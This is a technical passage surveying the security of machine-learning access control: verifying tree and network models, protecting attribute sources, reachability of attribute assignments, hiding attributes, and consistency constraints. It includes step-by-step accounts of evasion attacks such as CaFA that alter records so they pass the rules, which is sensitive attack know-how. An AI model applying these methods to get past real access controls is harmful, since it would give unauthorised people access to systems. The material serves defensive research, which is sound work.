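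Verification time also depends on the size and type of model. In the experiments of *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees* (2025), it grew exponentially with model size, and random forests took about ten times as long to verify as boosted trees. A defender who expects to verify a model can choose one that is easier to check. In *Verifiable Boosted Tree Ensembles* (2024), a restricted way of building the ensemble cut verification time on one data set from 902 seconds to 2.

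Measuring how much a model depends on an attribute across all possible inputs is much harder. In *Quantifying Sensitivity for Tree Ensembles*, Naik, Garg and colleagues (2026) counted the input regions in which a small change to a chosen attribute, with everything else fixed, shifts the output by more than a set amount. On ensembles of 10 to 100 trees with depths of 3 to 6, their program finished 1,552 of 3,194 cases within 30 minutes each, about twice as many as the next best tool. The program finished fewer than half of the cases in which the ensemble contained more than 400 different comparisons. A defender could use such a count to decide which unfrozen attributes deserve attention, but the guarantee does not depend on it.

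Lawless and colleagues could check a whole group of people in under five seconds on average for linear models with 21 to 43 inputs. They expect tree ensembles to need new algorithms for this check.

Verification tools can now handle small neural networks easily. The main track of the 2026 competition had 3,373 problems, and the best tool solved 3,164 of them. One set of problems involved networks that advise aircraft on avoiding collisions, with five inputs and 300 neurons, and the fastest tools settled many of these in one to three seconds. In another set, the tools had to determine whether a network with 30 inputs and 128 hidden neurons gives the same answer throughout a box of possible inputs. Two tools solved all 1,080 of these problems within 20 seconds each, proving 418 boxes safe and finding a counterexample in each of the other 662.

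Another set of problems uses up to 100 inputs and accepts only answers in which every input is exactly 0 or 1, as one-hot encoded categories also require. Four tools solved all 100 problems. The networks that Nobi and colleagues attacked had up to 50 layers and more closely resemble the competition's image classifiers. On one of those classifiers, which has 3.6 million parameters, the best tool solved 89% of the problems. But those problems involve tiny changes to many pixels, whereas a requester may be able to switch to a different category.

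Verifiers can also be wrong. Ladner and colleagues list one incorrect result for the winning tool, 58 for nnenum and 94 for NeuralSAT, including cases where a tool reported a counterexample without supplying a valid one. Different software can also compute slightly different outputs for the same network, so the organisers tolerate differences of up to 0.0001. A defender should therefore want the highest score to be clearly below the threshold, and preferably a second tool to give the same result.

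Checking every pair of user and resource separately can take months, even at about a second per check. Each simulated system in Nobi's experiment had about 5,000 users and 5,000 resources, or 25 million pairs. At 0.9 seconds each, one processor would need about 260 days. Requesters who share a reachable set need only one check between them. If the frozen user attributes occur in 300 combinations and the resources fall into 200 types, with the model treating all resources of a type alike, 60,000 checks are enough. At 4.1 seconds each, those checks would take just under three days.

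### What happens after retraining

A proof about one model does not cover the model after retraining. Suppose the organisation retrains the model in the worked example and the weight of login activity rises from 1 to 1.3. With the role frozen at 0 and expertise capped at 0.5, the highest possible score is now −2 + 0.75 + 1.3 = +0.05, which would grant access. The first requester's actual score rises only from −1.6 to −1.57, so a test on current records would still show a denial, even though manipulated attributes could now turn it into a grant.

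Accuracy does not reveal the difference either. Kothari and colleagues trained a boosted tree model and a random forest on the same credit data and found them about equally good at predicting repayment. Yet 22.3% of the applicants refused by the boosted trees could not reverse the denial, compared with 31.3% for the random forest. Hossain and colleagues compared an ordinary boosted model, which was 72.8% accurate, with one trained to leave people a way to reverse a refusal, which was 71.9% accurate. Their search found a manageable way to do so for 9% of the people refused by the ordinary model and 91% of those refused by the other. They intended that change, but a model could also drift in the same direction by accident.

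The defender therefore has to repeat the check after every retraining, before the new model makes any decisions. A reachable set depends on the attributes and the restrictions, not on the model, so Kothari and colleagues can reuse their lists of records to check the new model, but solvers for trees and networks have to examine the new model's thresholds or weights. Researchers are studying how much work one check can save the next, for example in *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) and *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks* (2026).

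If the new model fails, the organisation can tighten a cap, freeze another attribute, raise the threshold or keep the old model while it trains a replacement that relies less on changeable attributes. In the worked example, lowering the expertise cap from 0.5 to 0.45 reduces the highest score to −0.025. The expert with a role of 0.3, who was already wrongly denied, then scores −0.165, slightly further from a grant.

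## Protecting attributes at their source, and handling missing ones

In the worked example, the denial is safe because the requester's role stays at 0 and their expertise never counts for more than 0.5. The calculation assumes both conditions, which in practice depend on a personnel office that assigns roles correctly, a database that the requester cannot write to, and a connection that delivers the stored value unchanged.

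The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) guide SP 800-162 defines attribute-based access control and discusses how to implement it, but gives no detailed recommendations on keeping attributes trustworthy. A later NIST guide, SP 800-205, *Attribute Considerations for Access Control Systems* (Hu, Ferraiolo and Kuhn, 2019), provides them. Its recommendations were meant for policies written by people, but a trained model depends on its attributes in the same way.

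### From the authority to the model

Every attribute needs an authority, the office or system entitled to set its value. In the NIST guide's example, the security office might be the authority for clearances and the personnel office for names. Nobody should be able to change their own clearance, and a requester must not be able to alter a resource's attributes to influence a decision. Separate write permissions enforce this, so an account that updates departments should not be able to update clearances.

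An authority may also have copied a value from somewhere unreliable. Hu and colleagues suggest grading attributes by origin, with low confidence for self-reported values, medium for values that someone has checked, and high for values from the original source. One record in their guide is marked as self-reported, taken from a federal jobs website and last changed in March 2015. Such a record may be good enough for a request for public information, but not for access to a sensitive system. A value cap needs a label like this so that the engine can check whether a claimed expertise of 0.9 comes with proof.

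Once the value is in a database, anyone with write access can change it, including someone using a stolen administrator account. A digital signature makes such changes detectable. The authority computes the signature from the value with a secret key, and the decision engine checks it with the matching public key. The check fails if someone has edited the value. The signature must also cover the user's identity and the attribute's name, or an attacker could copy a colleague's signed clearance into their own record. The guide also recommends logging and auditing every change.

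Next, the value travels to the decision engine, sometimes through intermediaries that repackage it. Encryption and signatures protect it from alteration, but an attacker could record a signed message and resend it after the authority has withdrawn the value. To prevent this replay, the engine includes new information in each query, and the provider has to sign that information along with its answer. An old recording would not contain it. If an intermediary has not verified a value itself, it needs to pass on evidence that someone with authority did.

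An authentic value can still be out of date. Hu and colleagues recommend keeping recent copies for use when the authority is unreachable, but someone who has just lost a privilege can exploit an old copy. If the security office withdraws a clearance in the morning and the engine is still using yesterday's copy, the former holder can keep using the clearance for as long as the connection stays down. A short expiry time limits this but causes more false denials during an ordinary outage. Updates also have to wait until a decision is finished. Otherwise the model might read a department from before a transfer and a job title from after it, and evaluate a combination that the person never had.

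The last signature check is usually at the engine, which then converts the values into numbers. Someone who can edit the table that assigns a code to each department can therefore change the model's input without changing a signed record. The conversion program and its tables need the same write restrictions and audits as the database.

None of these measures helps if the attacker controls the source. A trusted source vouches for the value of an attested attribute and protects it against alteration, but a compromised source can attest a false value. For example, a compromised location sensor can put a valid signature on a false location. In *Proactive Risk Assessment for Preventing Attribute-Forgery Attacks to ABAC Policies*, Rubio-Medrano, Claramunt and colleagues consider attackers who forge attributes by compromising the systems that supply them, and argue for assessing that risk in advance.

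### Which values the assignment rules permit

A requester may not need to break any of these protections if the organisation's own procedures let someone assign the value the requester wants. Reachability analysis takes a user's current attributes and the rules on who may assign which values, and checks whether any sequence of permitted changes leads to a given result.

*Security Analysis in Role-Based Access Control*, by Li and Tripunitara, proposed this kind of analysis for roles, because an organisation that delegates administration may lose some control over its resources. *Reachability Analysis for Role-based Administration of Attributes*, by Jin, Krishnan and Sandhu (2013), extended it to attributes in general. In their model, each rule lets members of an administrative role assign a specified value to a user whose current attributes meet a condition. Some attributes, such as clearance,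 hold one value at a time, and a new value replaces the old one. Others, such as projects or skills, hold a list, and administrators add or delete entries.

In their opening example, an officer with secret clearance works full time. One rule lets a manager raise an officer from secret to top secret clearance, provided the officer does not work part time. A second rule allows a change from full time to part time regardless of clearance. If the manager raises the clearance first and the officer then moves to part-time work, both changes follow the rules, but the officer ends up working part time with top secret clearance, which the first rule seemed to exclude. In the opposite order, the first rule would have blocked the promotion. The organisation could close the gap by allowing the change to part-time work only for officers whose clearance is below top secret.

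Every value in that final record is true, and the proper authority has signed it. A model trained on no examples of part-time workers with top secret clearance would still have to return a decision, and nothing in its training would indicate which decision is right.

The form of the rules determines how hard the analysis is. In the table, "polynomial" means that the analysis time grows no faster than a fixed power of the number of rules and values. For an NP-complete problem, a proposed sequence of changes is quick to check, but nobody knows a method that always finds one quickly. PSPACE-complete problems are at least as hard, and the sequence may be extremely long.

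| Attributes and rules | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| No restrictions | PSPACE-complete |
| Single values; each rule looks only at the attribute it changes | polynomial |
| Single values; rules look at other attributes too, but never require that a value be absent | PSPACE-complete |
| Lists; no rule requires that a value be absent | polynomial |
| Lists; no deletions, and only one condition under which each value can be added | polynomial |
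| Lists; no deletions, but several alternative conditions for a value | NP-complete |

Lists are easier to analyze than single values when no rule requires an entry to be absent, because adding an entry never blocks a later change. A program can apply every permitted addition and repeat until nothing changes. A new single value, however, overwrites the old one. Moving a user to finance removes them from the software department, and another rule may require that membership. An attribute may therefore have to change back and forth many times before the user has all the desired values at once.

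The fast algorithms of Jin and colleagues took less than 30 milliseconds on average in tests on randomly generated rules for up to 30 attributes with up to 30 values each. All of these tests had a solution. The algorithms also return the sequence of changes and the administrative role that makes each one, which indicates how much help an attacker would need. For example, a sequence that uses only the manager role may need just one dishonest or careless manager.

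The analysis assumes that the administrators all cooperate, so it covers a requester with helpers. It takes the membership of administrative roles as given, so it does not cover a requester who becomes an administrator. *Policy Analysis for Administrative Role Based Access Control without Separate Administration* (Yang, Gofman and colleagues) drops the separation between administrators and ordinary users for role-based systems. *Reachability Analysis for Attributes in ABAC with Group Hierarchy* (Gupta and Sandhu, 2021) studies another way to gain attributes, in which users inherit them from their groups. Anyone who can add a member to a group can then in effect assign the group's attributes.

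For a learned system, the defender needs to know exactly which records a requester can reach. With roles, it is enough to check whether a user can get at least the roles they want, because an extra role never takes permissions away. Jin and colleagues point out that an extra attribute value might. In a neural network, an extra value can make access either more or less likely. When the attributes are lists and the rules are too complicated for an exact answer, a defender can ignore every condition that requires a value to be absent and compute the largest list of values that the remaining conditions allow. Every record the requester can reach combines values from that list, so if the model denies all such combinations, it denies every reachable record. Some combinations may be impossible, and the check raises a false alarm if the model grants access to one of them.

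### True values acquired to gain access

A signature check establishes only that the authority issued an attribute's value. If the model opens a file to holders of a training certificate, the check catches a person who forges the certificate but passes one who takes the course to get the file. A thief who copies a genuine device profile may also pass.

When a written rule gives access to people who have taken a course, the organisation usually wants people to take it, because somebody decided that trained people should have access. A trained model may instead have learned a coincidence. Suppose most of the payroll staff once attended a spreadsheet course, and the model learned to associate the course with payroll files. Anyone in the company can book a place, so an employee outside payroll can take the course, acquire a true, signed attribute, and move closer to access that nobody meant to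 give them.

Attestation can't prevent this, so the organisation has to limit how people acquire the value or how much it influences the score. It can require a second person's approval, impose a waiting period, or cap the course's contribution to the score. Reachability analysis is useful here because it includes every value the rules permit, whatever the requester's motive.

### Gaining access by withholding a fact

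A requester can also leave out a true fact that counts against them, which is called attribute hiding. This works whenever a system treats a missing fact as false.

*Towards Reasonability Properties for Access-Control Policy Languages* (Tschantz and Krishnamurthi, 2006) uses a university policy as an example. Faculty members may assign grades, students may not, and anyone who is not a faculty member may enrol in courses. A request to enrol identifies someone as a student but omits whether they are also faculty. If the system assumes that an unlisted attribute is absent, it allows the enrolment, and would do so even if the person were faculty. If the system requires an explicit statement that the person is not faculty, the enrolment rule does not apply yet, and the system can ask for more information.

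They call a policy language safe if adding information to a request never turns a grant into a denial:

if q ⊑ q′, then decision(q) ≤ decision(q′)

Here q ⊑ q′ means that q′ contains everything in q and possibly more, and denials rank below grants. In a safe language, the organisation only has to ensure that every fact in a request is true. In an unsafe one, it also has to ensure that the request is complete, and signatures on individual facts cannot guarantee that.

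Crampton and Morisset (2012) named the attack in *PTaCL* and designed a policy language to resist it. In their example, company A opens its confidential files to its employees, unless they also work for B, a direct competitor. If someone employed by both can suppress the entry for B, the request lists only A, and the system grants it. Crampton and Morisset call this partial hiding. The person could also suppress the employer attribute entirely.

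PTaCL handles complete suppression by distinguishing three results when it compares a rule with a request: the value matches, the attribute is present with a different value, or the attribute is missing. If the attribute is missing, the system evaluates the request both with and without the rule and keeps the set of possible outcomes. It should then grant access only if every outcome is a grant. Policy authors can mark an attribute as optional, so that the system treats a missing value as a mismatch. This is convenient but allows the attack again, because a rule that denies access to B's employees no longer applies to someone who doesn't name an employer.

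Partial hiding is harder to stop, because a list that contains only A looks complete. Crampton and Morisset prove that if the attribute source always returns either all the values of an attribute or none, and the rules avoid the optional marking, withholding information can only add to the set of possible outcomes, so it never gains the requester access. They also prove that, without that assumption about the source, hiding gains nothing if the policy is built without negation. The usual ways of combining rules, such as letting any denial override a grant, need negation in PTaCL, so most practical policies would depend on the source returning all values or none.

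*Automated Certification of Authorisation Policy Resistance* (Griesmayer and Morisset, 2013) presents a tool for finding attribute-hiding attacks. The paper calls a policy resistant if every request that contains an allowed request is also allowed. One of its example policies denies Austrians and admits everyone else, so a person with French and Austrian citizenship can get in by hiding the Austrian one. Another admits French citizens and denies everyone else. This policy is resistant because hiding a citizenship can never gain someone access. But it admits the dual citizen even when they show both citizenships, so an organisation that wanted to exclude all Austrians could not simply replace the first policy with the second.

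With 193 countries, a complete check would have to cover 2¹⁹³ possible sets of citizenships. Griesmayer and Morisset reduce the number by treating all values that a policy does not mention as one, which leaves four requests for the policy against Austrians. They also test only the removal of one value at a time. This is enough because, if hiding several values turns a denial into a grant, removing them one by one must change the decision from denial to grant at some step, and the test covers every such step. The time still grows exponentially with the number of values that the policy mentions. Of 300 randomly generated policies, 252 were resistant, but the two researchers warn that real policies could do better or worse.

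*On missing attributes in access control* (Crampton, Morisset and Zannone, 2015) showed that when an attribute is missing, PTaCL and the standard policy language XACML can return sets of decisions that don't match the outcomes actually possible. Suppose one rule grants access to Austrians and another grants it to everyone else. The answer should be a grant whatever the missing citizenship is, but a system that evaluates each rule separately has to allow for the possibility that neither applies. Evaluating every complete request that the partial one could stand for avoids this, but there may be far too many. Morisset, Willemse and Zannone made this approach practical by encoding policies as decision diagrams, which store many cases compactly, and by excluding requests that describe impossible situations. In seconds, they analysed two real-world cases that the original method could not have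 handled. *A Rigorous Framework for Specification, Analysis and Enforcement of Access Control Policies* (2016) describes another tool for written policies, which uses logic solvers and covers missing attributes and erroneous values.

### What a learned model does with a blank field

These guarantees rely on the structure of written rules. A trained model has no separate rules whose outcomes a program could combine, and any attribute may count for or against a request. Missing values may also be more likely, because Nobi and colleagues' design uses data that other systems collected for their own purposes, and an email or storage system may work well with half its fields empty.

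A neural network needs a number for every input, so the programmer has to encode blanks as numbers too. With one-hot encoding, the simplest choice is a row of zeros, but that pattern may never have occurred in training, in which case the network's response to it is arbitrary. Another choice is to add an "unknown" category, whose effect the model learns from past records with blanks. If those records mostly belonged to long-serving staff who joined before the field existed and had broad access, the model will learn to count a blank in favor of granting access.

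Suppose a model adds up a score for each user, and the engine grants access if the score is above 0. One attribute records outside employment. "None" adds 0.5 to the score, "competitor" subtracts 2 and "other" adds nothing. Erin and Frank score 0.6 on their remaining attributes, and Grace scores 2.5. Erin works for a competitor and has hidden it. Frank and Grace have no outside job, but a server failure has left this field blank for both of them.

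| Treatment of the blank | Erin | Frank | Grace |
|---|---|---|---|
| True value, for comparison | −1.4, denial | +1.1, grant | +3.0, grant |
| Refuse incomplete records | denial | denial | denial |
| Fill in "none", the commonest value | +1.1, grant | +1.1, grant | +3.0, grant |
| Assume the worst value | −1.4, denial | −1.4, denial | +0.5, grant |

Refusing every incomplete record stops Erin but also locks out Frank and Grace. It would also let anyone who can disrupt the attribute server cause false denials across the organisation. Filling in a default lets honest people keep working but also gives Erin access to the file. Using a row of zeros has the same effect here, since Erin's score would then be 0.6.

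Guessing missing values more carefully doesn't solve the problem. *Handling Incomplete Information in Policy Evaluation using Attribute Similarity* explores using similarity between attributes to make access decisions when information is missing. Such methods suit values that go missing by accident, but an attacker will withhold a value that would make them look worse than the people they resemble. Even if only one employee in a hundred works for a competitor, the share among people who have that field blank could be much higher.

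Assuming the worst value for a missing attribute gives a guarantee like the one Tschantz and Krishnamurthi define. The engine computes the lowest score over all possible completions of the record and grants access only if that score is above the threshold. The true record is one of those completions, so if the engine grants access on the incomplete record, it would also have granted access on the true one. Hiding another attribute only adds completions, which can lower the minimum but never raise it. The guarantee holds for any model, as long as the engine considers every value the requester might really have.

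The result differs from a refusal only for people like Grace, whose other attributes are strong enough that the missing value cannot matter. As more fields go blank, fewer people will be in that position, and the number of completions to try multiplies. When there are too many to try, the engine can use a lower bound on the score, calculated with the methods that verify trees and networks. If the bound is too low, the result is an unnecessary denial, not a false permit. Excluding impossible combinations, as Morisset and colleagues do for written policies, reduces both the work and the unnecessary denials. In a monotone model, where raising an attribute never lowers the score, the worst case is the lowest value of each missing attribute.

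The engine receives identical records from Erin and Frank, so it cannot distinguish them however it treats the blank. To tell them apart, the engine has to get the missing value from the authority. Tschantz and Krishnamurthi describe a system that starts with readily available information and requests more only when the policy needs it. The worst-case score would let a learned system do the same. Grace's request can go through at once, while Frank's has to wait until the server is back. Fixed deny rules also need to handle missing values, since a rule against competitors' employees may not apply to a record that lists no employer.

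If Erin's record listed two employers and only the competitor's name had disappeared, the field would not be blank, so the engine would not make its worst-case assumption. The authority can prevent this by signing the whole list as a single statement, so removing one entry invalidates the signature. It should also sign an explicit "none" for people with no outside job, so an empty field always means information is missing.

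## Checking that attribute values fit together

Signatures protect only the attributes that an authority signs, but the organisation can check the others against one another. If a company has no sales representatives in its payroll department and a record lists one there, somebody has probably altered the job title or the department. A consistency constraint is a rule that attribute values must satisfy together. The decision engine tests each record against a list of these constraints and refuses the request if the record breaks one, even if the model would have granted it.

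Suppose Heidi's record lists a department (sales), a job title (sales representative), a contract (contractor), a clearance (low), a year of joining (2023) and years of service (3). Several kinds of rule could apply to it:

| Kind of rule | Example | Altered record that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Range | Years of service is a whole number from 0 to 50 | 3.4 years of service |
| Allowed categories | Department is exactly one of accounts, sales and payroll | 0.8 sales and 0.45 payroll |
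| Functional dependency | Everyone with the same job title is in the same department | A sales representative in payroll |
| Denial constraint | No contractor has high clearance | A contractor with high clearance |

In a functional dependency, one attribute determines another. Here the job title determines the department but not the reverse, since sales has managers as well as representatives. A denial constraint lists conditions that must never hold together, either in one record or across two. For example, nobody who joined later than a colleague should have more years of service. If Heidi claimed 12 years and a colleague who joined in 2019 had 7, the two records would break that rule. Denial constraints can also express functional dependencies. For any two records x and x′, the rule on job titles is

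not (x.title = x′.title and x.department ≠ x′.department)

Ranges and allowed categories are easy to write down because the database's designer already knows the permitted values. Checking them is enough to exclude fractional categories. Rules that relate several attributes are harder to get right. The measurements of these rules below come from loan applications, bank customers, network traffic and similar tabular data, and none of the success rates come from access control systems.

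### Writing rules by hand and mining them from data

People who know a field can write many of its rules themselves. For a set of loan applications, Simonetto, Dyrmishi and colleagues (2021), in *A Unified Framework for Adversarial Attack and Defense in Constrained Feature Space*, identified ten rules that relate attributes. One is the formula for the instalment I on a loan L at interest rate R over T periods:

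I = L × R(1 + R)^T / ((1 + R)^T − 1)

At 1% a month, a loan of 10,000 over 36 months has an instalment of 332.14. If an applicant changes the loan to 8,000 but not the instalment, the record breaks the rule linking these values, because no such loan can exist at that rate and term. A network traffic data set needed far more rules, 360 in all.

Hand-written rules can also be wrong about real people. *CaFA* (Ben-Tov, Deutch and colleagues, 2025) used four rules about a bank's customers, taken from earlier work. One is that students are single and no older than 35. This is true of 99.8% of the records, but a bank that enforced it would turn away a genuine 36-year-old student.

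A program can instead mine rules from records that the organisation trusts. Valiant's algorithm (1984) starts with every rule it can express and removes each one that a real record breaks. *On the Robustness of Domain Constraints* (Sheatsley, Hoak and colleagues, 2021) extended the algorithm from yes-or-no attributes to categories and, by sorting values into bins, to continuous attributes.

Suppose the trusted records include contractors with low and medium clearance, and permanent employees with medium and high clearance. These records leave two rules: no contractor has high clearance, and no permanent employee has low clearance. The first rule may reflect company policy. The second may exist only because no permanent employee happened to have low clearance at the time, in which case the system would lock out the next permanent employee hired with low clearance. Conversely, if someone mistakenly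 recorded even one contractor as having high clearance, that record would eliminate the first rule, which the defender most wants to keep.

A mined rule set can therefore reject real records and admit impossible ones. Sheatsley and colleagues call a rule set complete if it accepts every possible record, and sound if it accepts only possible records. They proved that the strictest version of their method accepts only the records it was mined from, which in access control would exclude any employee with a new combination of values. They therefore used the most permissive version, in which each rule lists one value per attribute and a record has to match at least one of those values. These rules wrongly rejected 1.7% of new, genuine network traffic records and 0.45% of new, genuine website records. But permissive rules can miss many impossible records, and in the example of contracts and clearances,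 this version would leave no rules at all.

Ben-Tov and colleagues measured both errors on the bank data. They counted how many genuine records each mined rule set rejected. Then they altered genuine records to break one of the four hand-written rules and counted how many of the altered records the mined rules accepted. Their denial constraints came from a mining program that allows each rule a violation rate of up to 1%, so one bad record does not eliminate a useful rule.

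| Mined rule set | Number of rules | Genuine records rejected | Rule-breaking records admitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valiant's algorithm, permissive version | 51,000 | 0.9% | 92.1% |
| Denial constraints, small set | 100 | 0.9% | 92.9% |
| Denial constraints, medium set | 5,000 | 11.7% | 24.9% |
| Denial constraints, large set | 3.5 million | 85.6% | 0% |

The medium set had the best balance, and Ben-Tov and colleagues used it to test attacks. It would be unacceptable as an automatic check on access requests, because a company with 5,000 employees and the same error rate would lock out about 585 of them. An organisation would do better to treat mined rules as suggestions and let someone in the personnel office decide which to enforce, since that person knows whether permanent employees can have low clearance.

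Rules also go out of date. When a company opens a second payroll office or merges two departments, genuine records start to break old rules. Sheatsley and colleagues suggest watching for a rise in rejections as a sign of such changes. They also suggest keeping track of which rules the program dropped because of each old record, so that it can restore those rules once the record no longer reflects current practice.

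A statistical check avoids fixed rules. *Addressing Key Challenges of Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in the Tabular Domain* (2024) describes a method that compares a record with others the model puts in the same class, rather than with ordinary records in general, to find alterations that would look normal in another class. For an access request that the model is about to grant, this would mean comparing the requester with people who already have access. Heidi's altered record might look ordinary among all employees but odd among payroll staff. The method rates how suspicious a record is, so the organisation still has to choose how many honest people it is willing to delay.

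### How CaFA makes an altered record consistent

CaFA is a white-box attack for testing neural networks that classify tabular data. It assumes that the attacker has sample data from which to mine rules. Applied to Heidi's record, it would work like this:

1. Before the attack, mine denial constraints from the sample. Rank them by how short they are, how much of the data supports them and how rarely real records break them, and keep about 5,000. Each rule compares the altered record with one real record.
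2. Perturb the record until the model's decision changes. As in LowProFool, the gradient shows which changes would help. But CaFA scales each step to the range of the attribute, rounds whole numbers, and moves a category directly to another valid category. Ordered attributes may move by at most a thirtieth of their range in this step. Suppose it changes Heidi's department to payroll, and the model now grants access.
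3. Project the record onto the rules, which means repairing it until it satisfies them all. A sales representative in payroll breaks the rule on job titles. CaFA allows a few attributes to change again, and a solver (a program that finds values satisfying a list of logical conditions) looks for a combination that works. It might change the job title to payroll clerk. CaFA searches for the smallest number of attributes it has to release, up to half of them.
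4. Give the repaired record to the model again, because the repair may have undone the attack. The attempt succeeds only if the record satisfies every rule and the model still gives the wrong answer.

An optional extension runs the perturbation repeatedly and each time freezes the attribute that contributed least. The final record then differs from the original in fewer attributes, so the attacker has less to change and is less likely to break a rule.

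Ben-Tov and colleagues tested CaFA on data about 10,000 phishing and legitimate websites, 45,000 bank customers, and 32,500 people whose income the model had to classify as high or low. Each data set has 10 to 13 attributes. The models were TabNet, a network designed for tabular data, and an ordinary neural network with five hidden layers. They classified 86% to 96% of unaltered records correctly. The table gives the share of attempts with the extension that both satisfied the mined rules and were misclassified.

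| Data | Model | Attacker without the rules | Attacker with the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing | Ordinary network | 47% | 59% |
| Phishing | TabNet | 30% | 44% |
| Bank | Ordinary network | 16% | 27% |
| Bank | TabNet | 9% | 18% |
| Income | Ordinary network | 20% | 32% |
| Income | TabNet | 22% | 44% |

The rules stopped many attacks. On the bank data, the attacker without the rules got a wrong answer from the ordinary network in 78% of attempts, but only 16% also satisfied the rules. A standard image attack got a wrong answer from the same network every time but satisfied the rules in 5% of attempts. Repairing the records recovered part of the loss. These rates count wrong answers in both directions, so, like Nobi's, they do not show how often the equivalent of a refusal became a grant.

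How much the rules help depends on their quality. CaFA succeeded in about 78% of attempts with one of the weakest rule sets for the bank data, and in about 30% with one of the best. Rule sets like the better one also reject more than one in nine genuine records.

A record can satisfy the mined rules and still be impossible. Ben-Tov and colleagues took 11 real phishing sites and tried to make the changes that each attack required. With their own attack, they succeeded for up to about 55% of the sites. For one site, they made the web address one character longer with one digit fewer, and added a function for sending email in a part of the script that never runs. The page looked and worked as before. However, following the mined rules made the attack no more practical than changing few attributes, because the mining program had not found subtle relations between the proportions of different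 links. A defender who relied on the same rules would also miss those impossible records.

### Why earlier studies disagreed about the protection

In 2020, consistency constraints seemed to offer little protection. In *Adversarial Examples in Constrained Domains*, Sheatsley, McDaniel and colleagues (2020) attacked models that detect network intrusions. In network traffic, some services run only over certain protocols. When the attack changed the service to one that requires TCP, it also changed the protocol to TCP and set every attribute that does not belong to a TCP connection to zero. The attack fooled the models more than 95% of the time. Even when the attacker could control only five randomly chosen attributes, about half of the attempts succeeded.

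A year later, Sheatsley and colleagues, many of whom were in the earlier group, concluded the opposite, that constraints make a model more robust. Using mined rules, they found that up to 82% of the records produced by a standard gradient attack were impossible. They repaired the records with a solver and counted those that still broke a rule as failed attacks. This restored up to 34% of the model's accuracy.

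Ben-Tov and colleagues later used the same kind of rules on the same phishing data, and their attack succeeded in 87.6% of attempts, compared with the 60% reported in 2021. Much of the protection measured in 2021 was therefore due to the weakness of the earlier attack. They credit the improvement mainly to steps suited to each attribute and repairs that change fewer attributes.

Results on the loan and network traffic data support the same conclusion. Simonetto and colleagues found that a standard gradient attack fooled a neural network on 22% of the loan records and all of the traffic records, but none of the altered records satisfied the rules. Repairing them afterwards did not help, because the solver either found no repair within the permitted distance or undid the attack. They then tried a genetic algorithm, which starts with copies of the real record, combines and mutates them over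 many generations, and favours those that fool the model, stay close to the original and satisfy the rules. It needs the model's scores but not its internals. It succeeded on 97.5% of the loan records and 100% of the traffic records. It succeeded less often against random forests, at rates between 5% and 42% on four data sets.

Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024) combined a faster gradient attack with this genetic search in *Constrained Adaptive Attack*. The gradient attack repairs the record in every round. If a rule fixes one attribute as a function of others, as with the instalment, the attack recalculates it. The slower genetic search runs only where the gradient attack fails. They attacked records such as rejected loans and detected phishing sites, so a successful attack here does correspond to turning a refusal into a grant.

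The tests covered 20 combinations of data set and neural network. One loan model classified 68.3% of the records correctly before the attack and none afterwards. On the network traffic data, which has hundreds of rules, two of the five neural networks stayed at 95.3% accuracy even when the attack used ten times as much genetic search. Another fell from 96.1% to zero, so rules that protect one model can fail to protect another.

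LowProFool, the attack in Nobi's experiment, found valid alterations that worked for only 3 records across all the combinations in this test, while the new gradient attack found them for more than 6,500. LowProFool's poor result makes it more likely that some of its successes in Nobi's experiment depended on impossible records.

Attackers can now build on published methods. Alhussien, Agrawal and Aleroud (2025), in *Augmented Tabular Adversarial Evasion Attacks with Constraint Satisfaction Guarantees*, adapted existing attacks so that every altered record satisfies the rules, with little extra computing time. *Constrained Adversarial Perturbation* (2025) describes how to compute a single alteration that can be used on many records, and how to learn rules from data. Defenders should assume that attackers can learn any rule that follows from the data.

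Testers still differ on how to count impossible records. Simonetto and colleagues treat them as failed attacks. *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models* (Silva, Maia and colleagues, 2026) gives them less weight instead, but it penalizes an invalid category only when the altered record is further from the original than a set threshold. A record that is 0.8 sales and 0.45 payroll could fall within that threshold and count in full, but a test of access control should count it as a failed attack.

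### Constraints inside a learned access control system

In *Toward secure and practical machine learning-based access control*, Balogun, GhasemiGol and colleagues (2026) argue that existing learned systems ignore the structural constraints and dependencies between attributes found in traditional attribute-based systems. They also argue that researchers have not tested the learned systems extensively against black-box attackers. They extended the objective function, which training optimizes, to include structural constraints, attribute weights and changing attributes.

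Balogun and colleagues built the system with five kinds of deep-learning model, using both synthetic and real-world data. The models were a deep belief network, TabTransformer, DeepFM, and two originally designed for sequences, a recurrent neural network and an LSTM. The deep belief network consistently performed best, but black-box attacks revealed "general vulnerabilities" across the systems. The researchers call for stronger defences and propose several possible mitigations.

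Nobi had put weights into the attacker's objective, where an attacker could ignore them, but Balogun and colleagues put them into the model's objective, which the attacker does not control. However, constraints in an objective function only influence what the model learns. A model trained this way may give a lower score to a sales representative in payroll, but it still grants access if the score exceeds the threshold. A separate check before the model would reject the record regardless of the score the model would give it. An organisation could use both the constraints and the check.

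*Designing Robust, Dynamic, AI-Powered Access Control for Insider Threat Mitigation* (Balogun, 2025) describes a system for written policies that instead uses correlated attributes to keep changing its rules, so that an insider finds it harder to predict what a rule will require.

### When the check helps

Suppose Heidi's company has three departments with two job titles each, two kinds of contract and three levels of clearance. These values form 3 × 6 × 2 × 3 = 108 combinations. The rule on job titles leaves 36 of them, and the rule on contractors reduces these to 30. How far the rules shrink Heidi's own reachable set depends on which attributes Heidi can alter:

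| Attributes Heidi can alter | Reachable records without rules | Reachable records with rules | Can Heidi appear to work in payroll? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Department and clearance | 9 | 2 | no |
| Department, clearance and job title | 54 | 12 | yes |

If the job title cannot be changed, the rule also protects the department, because a sales representative can only be in sales. The defender then has only two records to test against the model. If Heidi can change the job title too, she needs only one more edit to satisfy the rule.

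A defender should therefore look for rules that tie a changeable attribute to a protected one, and check which direction each rule works in. Freezing the department instead of the job title would keep Heidi out of payroll but still let her falsely claim to be a sales manager. Rules that involve other people's records can also help. If every employee's department must match their manager's, Heidi would also have to list a payroll manager as her own or alter her current manager's record.

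Where no useful rule exists, a defender can create one by adding an attribute calculated from the others. Simonetto and colleagues found this as effective as retraining the model on attacked records. In access control, the engine would have to compare the calculated value with a stored copy, because a value recalculated from an altered record would always match that record. An attacker who knows the formula and can edit the copy can still make the two match, a weakness that a digital signature does not have.

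If the rules don't check values against a protected attribute, Heidi can copy the department, job title and clearance of a real contractor in payroll. No rule about the values in a single record can reject that copy without also rejecting the real contractor.

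## Training the model so that changeable attributes count for less

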